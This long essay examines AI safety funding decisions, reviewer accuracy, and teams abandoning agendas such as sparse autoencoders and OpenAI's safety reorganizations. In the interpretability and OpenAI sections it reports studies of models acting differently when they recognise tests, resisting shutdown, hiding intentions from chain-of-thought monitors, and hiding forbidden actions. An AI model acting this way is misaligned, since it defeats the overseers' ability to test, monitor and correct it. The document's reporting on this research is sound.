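Arkose, which called machine learning professionals to interest them in safety research, had some evidence of success. Of the 311 people it called, 52% gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or two in five of everyone called. Arkose had found 179 of the 311 by emailing people with papers at the leading machine learning conferences, a group that programmes for newcomers rarely reach. But people are often enthusiastic just after a pleasant conversation, and the survey could not measure how many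 went on to do safety research.

A funder could reasonably have found this unconvincing, or could have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. Arkose suggested the second explanation, but only as a guess, because the funders told it so little. Arkose still thinks the right team could succeed with this kind of outreach, but without a fuller explanation from the funders, a successor would not know what to change.

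AI Safety Support, the group that helped newcomers, closed after a misunderstanding between donors. Its money ran out while it waited to hear back from the Long-Term Future Fund about its application. Its founder was also talking to an individual who could have funded the group for a year, but this person hesitated because they took the fund's delay as a sign that it had some concern about the group. In fact the fund was short of money. The founder learned this only a few days after announcing the closure, and believed that the fund would already have rejected a weak application. By then the founder was burnt out and would not have continued even with full funding.

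Economists call this pattern an information cascade, in which people copy each other's decisions because they assume the others know something. Several refusals can then provide little more evidence than one. If five funders each examine a project and decline it, that gives five pieces of evidence, though perhaps imperfect ones. But if four of them are waiting to see what the fifth does, there may be no evidence at all. The risk is high in AI safety because so few donors matter and applicants often can't see why any of them has hesitated.

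The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) mainly lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, but also published some research. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. With 30 days to go, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, made a last public appeal for money, warning that closure would damage relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

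In a post-mortem, a former employee puts part of the blame on CAIP itself, saying it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The employee at first suspected that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

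The post-mortem also argues that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Funders say they worry that advocacy can backfire, for instance by turning AI safety into a partisan issue, whereas failed research usually just wastes effort. The employee estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, and that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists. These numbers could reflect bias, since grantmakers may favour the kind of work they used to do, but funders with good reasons to be wary of advocacy would spend and hire in the same way. CAIP probably lost support partly because of its quality and partly because it did advocacy, so its closure is weak evidence about whether a better-run group doing the same work would have found support.

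Selection seems to have worked better in the case of Coordinal Research, a small startup that tried to automate safety experiments. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined its request for about $1 million, citing too little research experience. The founder was more critical, describing two splits with co-founders, an interface that a friend could not work out how to use, and tools that AI companies kept overtaking with their own products. In its last months the startup achieved strong scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the founder says newer models soon matched them without its software. The founder regrets spending so long building for personal use instead of producing results that funders could see.

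Even here, ability and persuasiveness are hard to separate. The founder refused to invent numerical estimates of how much the project would reduce risk, and later thought this was a mistake. Funders who rely on such estimates will partly select for people who are willing to make them.

### How well reviewers can rank research

Few of these cuts began with someone trying to find the weakest work. The best evidence on whether reviewers can find it comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score each grant application.

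Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants whose scores differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling grant and one at the edge of the bottom sixth. The lower-scoring grants led to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, institutions and career stage, so the panels were not just favoring well-known applicants.

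This supports the idea of pruning, but only to a point. A grant with the worse score still received about 85% as many citations, so cutting it would lose a good deal. The scores also seem less useful near the top. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data for grants with scores in the best fifth and found that ranking within this group was a poor predictor of later productivity.

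Individual reviewers do much worse than panels do on average across thousands of grants. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications in cancer research. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than ratings of two different applications, so scores seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

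The test was hard because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, 16 at the first attempt and nine after the applicants revised them. Reviewers would surely agree more if the set included some hopeless proposals. But a funder under pressure to cut its existing grants faces much the same task as Pier's reviewers did, since every grant on its list has already passed review.

In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues (2025) used past review scores to identify the lowest-rated grants, which a 40% smaller budget would not have covered. They then looked for links between these grants and 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. Patents for 40 of the drugs directly acknowledged NIH support, and 14 of those drugs were linked to at least one of the excluded grants. Patents for 331 drugs cited NIH-funded research. For 286 drugs, more than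 half of the 557, the cited research included work funded by an excluded grant.

The figure of 286 is weaker evidence against reviewers than it looks, because a drug's patents can cite many papers. If each cited paper had a 40% chance of coming from an excluded grant, a drug with four cited papers would have an 87% chance of a link, close to the observed 86% (286 of 331). A citation also does not prove that the drug's makers needed the research. The 14 drugs out of 40 are stronger evidence. If the scores had been good at identifying the grants that lead to drugs, the excluded grants should have accounted for far fewer than 35% of the direct links. The sample is small, but it suggests that low-ranked grants produce a fair share of the rare successes on which a field's value may depend.

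AI safety grantmakers have a harder job than NIH panels in some ways, because they often judge young agendas with no settled methods and can't yet check their past decisions against anything as concrete as an approved drug. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment in this field directly, using 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experts had labelled the better one. They estimated that humans would match the labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model matched them 60% of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

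With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would get 46 right, give or take about five, so 60% is only modest evidence of any skill. The human result is much better than guessing, but it measures agreement with experts, who may share mistaken ideas about what will matter. Accuracy in judging the real value of research could be well below 77%.

The formula for net gain gives a rough idea of whether 77% is good enough. Suppose a funder looks at two ten-person teams and closes the one it thinks is worse. That team's members move to work of average value (1 unit per person per year), and the other inputs keep their earlier illustrative values. The table shows the expected net result when the gap between the teams is moderate (0.5 units against 1.5) and when it is large (0 against 2).

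| How often the funder picks the worse team | Moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | −19 | −19 |
| 60% | −14 | −9 |
| 77% | −5.5 | +8 |
| 100% | +6 | +31 |

With a moderate gap, the funder needs to be right 88% of the time to break even, because each closure also loses the field some people and some months of work, and carries some risk of having to start again. With a large gap, 69% is enough. Large gaps should also be easier to see, so a funder with ordinary human judgment can gain by closing work that is clearly failing. It will tend to lose if it ranks respectable teams and cuts the bottom few, as a fixed percentage budget cut requires.

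## Teams that ended their own agendas

Pruning in AI safety should work best when teams end their own agendas. Researchers know far more about their own agenda than a grant reviewer does, including which experiments failed and were never published. They also have strong reasons to continue, since they have built skills and reputations on the work, so their decision to stop is better evidence of a failing agenda than a rejected grant application. A team that changes direction usually keeps its staff and budget, which should make it easier to move people and money to other work.

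Two leading interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, moved away from their main agendas in 2025 and 2026. MIRI gave up its main research programme in 2020 and parted with a second group of researchers in 2024. Redwood Research also changed its programme after losing confidence in earlier work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces several thousand numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that the network loses little this way if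 few concepts are active at once. If this explanation is right, researchers can't find the concepts by studying neurons one at a time and need another way to extract them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that does the extracting. Researchers build and use one in five steps:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives one list of numbers, x.
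2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = σ(W₁x + b₁). Researchers call the entries of f latents. The function σ sets weak latents to zero, either by giving each one a threshold or by keeping only the strongest few.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the latents: x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Each latent contributes its own fixed pattern of activations, in proportion to how active it is.
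4. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the loss as small as possible, where loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents). The first term is the rebuilding error. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate.
5. Researchers, or another language model, read the texts on which a latent is most active and write a description of it, such as "question marks". They test the description by using it to predict how the latent will respond to other texts.

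The SAE training loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Researchers hoped that if an SAE had to represent each token with only a few latents, those latents would match the concepts the model uses. They could not check this directly because nobody has a list of those concepts.

The copies were also poor. In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when an SAE's copy replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed but also wanted to measure how fully people can explain when each latent is active. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the field didn't know how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

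### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported a test of how useful SAEs were. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, SAEs should already help with some simpler task. They chose spotting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

The simple alternative was a linear probe. Researchers make one by labelling prompts as harmful or harmless, recording the model's activations on them, and fitting a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A probe takes little compute but doesn't explain its classifications. The team expected it to do well on the kinds of prompt it had been trained on. They expected a classifier limited to a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have to rely on the concept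 of harm and would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different collections. Some of these prompts were jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards) that the classifiers had never seen. Others contained alarming text but made an innocent request, such as repeating the text in capitals, so a classifier could not succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

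| What the classifier could use | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's copy of the activations | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The copy from an SAE trained further on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse |
| One latent | Much worse | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |

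The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. At 0.999, the linear probe got about one pair in a thousand wrong. When it used the SAE's copy of the same activations, it got about one in twenty wrong. The SAE had evidently lost information useful for this task, especially on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap between classifiers using the latents and the linear probe.

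Smith and colleagues could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. Or they may have represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that the classifier was no more likely to rely on the real ones. A better SAE could fix some of these other problems.

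The one thing the SAEs did well was reveal spurious patterns in the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by spotting punctuation. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understated the value of SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that simple methods without SAEs could find such patterns about as well.

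Smith and colleagues said that the probing results alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour, and most of the successes involved rather artificial tasks. Researchers had also found flaws in SAEs. In feature absorption, for instance, a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent activates instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, discussed further flaws.

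The team decided to "deprioritise" basic research on SAEs for now. It kept using them as a tool, said that others should still work on them, and suggested goals for that work. It also guessed that the field had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs. This conclusion is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that SAEs don't work.

### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thought the experiment had not tested SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not do better on new prompts. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, which Marks had never seen much reason to believe. On this view, the results showed a limit of interpretability on a task where it was unlikely to help.

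A reader in the same discussion thought the test unfair for another reason. Suppose the model uses a concept close to harmful intent but slightly different from the one the prompt labellers had in mind. An SAE that correctly finds the model's concept will still score worse than a probe fitted to the human labels. The reader proposed testing instead whether SAEs help predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request.

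Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was one reason among several, though an emotionally salient one. Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding good uses for them would not be so hard, and that if people justify a tool on practical grounds, it should work on tasks they care about.

Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought some of them should lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. When such a method beats an SAE, it means people can do the job without understanding the model.

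Marks still saw a use for interpretability where nobody can collect data that separates a wanted pattern from an unwanted one. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove gender information from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They did this without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that suitable data would often be unavailable in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

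The objections are stronger against the test than against the team's decision. One classification task can't show whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. But the team was deciding how much time to spend on SAEs, and repeated disappointing results on useful tasks are relevant to that choice even if each can be explained without faulting SAEs.

The argument that the tool needed more time is harder to dismiss. The DeepMind team changed course less than two years after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 study that drew them into SAE research. Smith and colleagues admitted that it is extremely hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones, and they pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change in training that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially.

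### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team, which had already given up SAEs, announced that by December 2025 it had also moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, which means explaining their behaviour fully from their internal parts. It would now work directly on problems that matter for making highly capable AI safe, using whatever methods worked.

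The team had two main reasons. Models had become more interesting to study, since they now sometimes schemed, cheated on tasks or recognized that they were being tested. The team was also disappointed with ambitious interpretability, in its own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments.

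The team also thought it had measured its progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 building SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active latents, without knowing how useful those improvements were. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to separate experiments, likewise warned that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Under the new approach, a project starts with a goal that would clearly help, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The researchers then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test the insight.

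Its main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on the usual alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a "steering vector" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

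The researchers made the most effective steering vector from just one pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although one hope for SAEs had been that they would find cleaner versions of such vectors. The researchers also solved the problem with only a sketchy understanding of the model.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that researchers may get good at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could pass a benchmark but miss real deception. The team's answer was to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to advance the goal.

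Another danger is that proxy tasks favour agendas that produce results gradually. The team wanted results within about ten years, preferably two to five, and believed that long projects can usually be divided into useful shorter steps. If complete reverse-engineering can be divided that way, a long run of failed tasks is good evidence against it. But if it is one of the long shots discussed earlier, with nearly all its value in a rare success at the end, the same tasks would show little progress until just before it succeeded. The team conceded that it could not rule out success with more time and investment. It recommended the pragmatic approach for the next researcher to join the field, but did not ask everyone to abandon complete reverse-engineering.

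### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes how models think at other levels of detail.

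In explaining the change, Lindsey stressed rising demand for interpretability, whereas the Google DeepMind team had stressed its disappointment with the old agenda. Developers check models for problems partly by reading their written reasoning, which works less well if a model can reason without writing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers may therefore have to rely more on tools that inspect activations directly.

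Models had also caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigating these often requires working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability researchers are well placed to do. Lindsey added that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so developers need to better understand what a given kind of training will do.

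The Anthropic team could therefore have stopped its older work to do something more urgent, even if the older work had been going well. So its change is weaker evidence against complete reverse-engineering than Google DeepMind's, although both teams moved in the same direction.

### What the teams could do afterwards

Whether these changes were pruning depends on what each team achieved because it stopped. The DeepMind team later investigated why models sometimes resist shutdown. It found small changes to a prompt that altered the behaviour in predictable ways, which is a good test of whether researchers have understood the cause. SAE research did not make this work impossible, but the change of agenda freed the researchers' time, and the arrival of models that resisted shutdown gave them something to study.

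The Sonnet 4.5 example is weaker evidence for pruning than it first appears. Lindsey's team did the work before December 2025, before most of the change in priorities that Lindsey described a year later. The team's main aim was still full understanding when it produced the pragmatic movement's favourite result. People who spend years on an ambitious agenda may learn skills that are useful elsewhere, in which case the old agenda deserves some credit for the new work.

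The clearest new product at Anthropic is the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each activation would change each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed conversion from activations to readable concepts at each layer.

Some positions produce noisy tables that spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described an improved version that sorts activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give bad readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. A tool like this could help with the monitoring problem Lindsey described, since it may show what a model is considering but doesn't write down.

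The new priorities may have contributed to the lens, but Anthropic developed it during the year of the change, so the dates don't show whether they did. Some of the older work also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) included a study of how to predict which internal features will steer a model's behaviour.

None of this proves that the changes were worthwhile, but the new work did not have to be much more valuable than the old to make them so. In the earlier formula's example, a fifth of the released people left the field and the rest lost half a year, so the new work had to be about 53% more valuable for the field to break even. If instead all ten people stay and lose only about five weeks, because they keep their colleagues, computers and most of their skills, the new work has to be only 12% more valuable, even with the same allowance for restarting the agenda and for lost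 entrants. Google DeepMind's team reported that its researchers' skills transferred well, and a change of direction inside a well-funded company probably resembles the second case.

### The researchers who carried on

Leaving an agenda also does less damage if others continue it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on understanding models by taking them apart. It lists Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision among the criticisms of the agenda, so the estimate was made after that team changed direction. It names Gao, Bushnaq and Chris Olah, who led much of Anthropic's early work, among others. Anthropic's shift may have reduced the number, but even if one team had been wrong to leave, the field would still have had people who understood the agenda.

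In 2026 the company Goodfire made the boldest case for continuing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence included a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another example seemed to show the network storing information about cars in a combination of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the second example with Olah in 2019, now thinks it did not show this, because no later part of the network recovers that information from the combination.

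According to Cammarata, many neurons look incoherent because they start by detecting one idea and then expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

Cammarata also retrained the old image model with ordinary design improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. A preliminary audit of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that about 90% of its neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) had one main job. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single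 job, and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

In firmer tests from a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

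The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because telling a relevant passage from random text is fairly easy. The researchers also tried a harder test. They removed a neuron and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

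If these findings hold up, Google DeepMind's team was right to stop improving SAEs, which would have been an elaborate solution to a mostly misconceived problem. But the findings would undermine the team's second decision, because the larger goal of understanding whole networks would be more achievable than the team believed in December 2025. People who know an agenda well may correctly see that their method is failing but be wrong about why, and therefore about what else to give up. Goodfire hasn't reached the larger goal either, since describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how huge numbers of them together produce a model's behaviour.

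The work has attracted serious commercial interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Ambitious interpretability could therefore find money and staff after two leading teams had moved to other work, although a buyer's interest does not make the science right.

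### MIRI's engineering programme

MIRI's first closure had no such successor. In 2017 the institute began an engineering-heavy programme to find new foundations for AI that would let people understand and align a system from the start, without relying on ordinary machine learning. It kept most of the results private. In December 2020 its leaders announced that this research had largely failed. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the work.

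The decision is much like Google DeepMind's. The people in charge had chosen the agenda themselves, worked on it for years and had strong reasons to want it to succeed. Their judgment that it was failing deserves considerable trust, especially because they had raised money for it and had to explain its failure to donors.

Marks could challenge Google DeepMind's experiment because the team had published its data sources, scores and doubts. MIRI had kept its work secret, so nobody outside could check it in the same way, or say whether a different group might have avoided the same mistakes. The secrecy also made the closure more damaging to the field, because only the people who were there could learn from the failure, and other teams might repeat it. Anyone who wanted to try the approach again would have to start by asking former staff what went wrong, and the person who ran the institute was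 not sure.

### MIRI and its agent foundations team

The second closure differed from the first because the researchers did not want to stop. Agent foundations had been MIRI's speciality since long before the engineering programme, and a small team that included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski continued it after 2020. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) explained that MIRI now put public communication and policy change first because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about policy. The success of OpenAI's models was one reason. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected and made them gloomier.

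In June MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. They no longer had enough hope in the work to keep sponsoring it, though they still thought it was good that someone was doing it.

These two opinions are compatible, since someone can think a project has a 2% chance of success, be glad that it exists, and still prefer to spend their own organization's time on something with better odds. The leaders were pessimistic largely because they doubted that mathematical research could pay off before AI became dangerous. That doubt depended as much on their forecast of AI progress as on their view of the mathematics. A reader who expects dangerous AI to arrive later could agree with them about the research and still want to keep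 the team.

One critic at first called the move a serious mistake but later came to favour an independent home for the research. Both views have merit. An institute provides salaries, administrative help and colleagues, which a small group of mathematicians would struggle to replace. But a team is in a weak position if it depends on leaders who no longer believe in its work. It can expect to have to defend that work at every budget, and talented newcomers may hesitate to join. Independence removes that problem, provided the team can find funding.

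Abram Demski had no funding arranged when the team left MIRI, and still had none a little over a month later. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, a blunter word than the institute had used. The discussions that led to the decision, and later grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. By August Demski was mostly taking a break from worrying about money to return to research.

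If "much" means about half, Demski had lost roughly three months of research before leaving MIRI and was still looking for funding. The earlier example's half-year for moving therefore looks realistic for an independent researcher, and may be too short. Some of the loss came before the closure, so a count starting on the day people left would miss it. Demski's account covers one person over about seven months, so it can't show how the other members fared or how much the group later published.

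The formula gives an unfavourable result for this kind of closure. People who return to the same agenda do no better work than before, so the field loses half a year of research for each researcher who loses half a year. Any gain has to come from how the institute uses the money and attention it saves.

MIRI was then considering a website, an online reference work and a book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. So whether the closure was pruning depends mainly on the value of public persuasion, which no one can judge from the researchers' own record. The leaders could have made the same bet with less harm by giving the team longer to find a new home. MIRI would have paid some additional salaries, but the researchers would not have had to look for grants while the institute was still deciding their future.

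## Whether released people and money go to better work

MIRI's former mathematicians had to find new funding before they could continue their research. Safety researchers who leave OpenAI rarely have that problem, because rival companies compete to hire them. OpenAI has also closed or merged one safety team after another since 2024, so what happened to those teams' members is a test of whether researchers move to better work when new jobs are easy to find.

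### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised share. The New Yorker later put the actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

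Closing a team frees only the resources it actually had, so dissolving Superalignment mainly freed people and can't have freed much computing power for other safety work.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI merged their team into its broader research organization. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint about the company's safety culture. More departures followed. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were left by August. Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a critic of the company, but OpenAI defended its safety record in response without offering another number.

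Of those who left, nearly all whose later work is public stayed in AI. Goldman names ten, including the two leaders, and most of them joined Anthropic. Leike began leading alignment research there within weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August but left Anthropic after about six months for another startup. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months and published no research in its first year, so outsiders can't judge whether his move helped safety. Kokotajlo turned to forecasting and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

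The research continued at Anthropic. In Superalignment's best-known study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor, and on language tasks it could reach roughly the level of GPT-3.5. In 2025 Burns and Leike, by then both at Anthropic, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which removed the supervisor. Their method searched for answers that were consistent with one another according to the model, then trained the model on them. On several standard tests, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

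Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong study, published an influential paper with OpenAI colleagues in March 2025 on what had been Superalignment's central problem, supervising a strong model with a weaker one. They found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating by reading its written reasoning, but that punishing the suspicious reasoning taught the stronger model to hide its intentions.

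So the retention share in the earlier formula was probably high and the time lost was short. That isn't enough to count the closure as pruning, because the same people might have done as well or better together at OpenAI with the computing power it had promised. But the example suggests that a research agenda can survive the end of its team when a well-funded rival wants the same people.

Besides publishing research, however, a company's safety staff test its models and argue about what is safe to release, and this work doesn't move with them when they leave. If 14 of 30 researchers go to a competitor and work just as well there, the field's total output is unchanged, but OpenAI has lost nearly half the people who were thinking about the long-term risks of its models. That loss is serious if the greatest danger comes from whichever leading company is least careful, but smaller if those researchers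 had little influence at OpenAI, which is roughly what many of them said.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how the company and the world could prepare for AI about as capable as people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI, to work with fewer constraints. OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other groups.

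Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. That work may have been better placed outside OpenAI, since an employee could hardly have been independent on how outsiders should audit the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards and later helped run Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Whether Campbell stayed within AI safety depends on how one defines the field, and Dustin Moskovitz, for one, would have defined it more narrowly. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* noted that people leaving OpenAI's safety teams in this period often cited changes in company culture and too little investment in safety.

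OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making sure that very capable AI benefits everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved all seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This probably did little to reduce research capacity, because the team's job was to promote the mission rather than research how to control AI, although Gizmodo described the team as Superalignment's successor.

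The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later. All seven people were still at the company in February, but at least one had left by July. Roles that a company creates during a reorganization may not last, so anyone measuring transfer should check again after about a year.

### Moving safety into model development

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Stan pointed out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

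OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Chen also said that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. His argument is reasonable because a team that first sees a model a few weeks before launch can do little except recommend a delay, whereas people who work alongside the developers can change how the model is trained.

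OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published later that month, gives an example. A few employees were using a model built for long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways that the usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A separate team that only ran the standard tests might not have found these problems.

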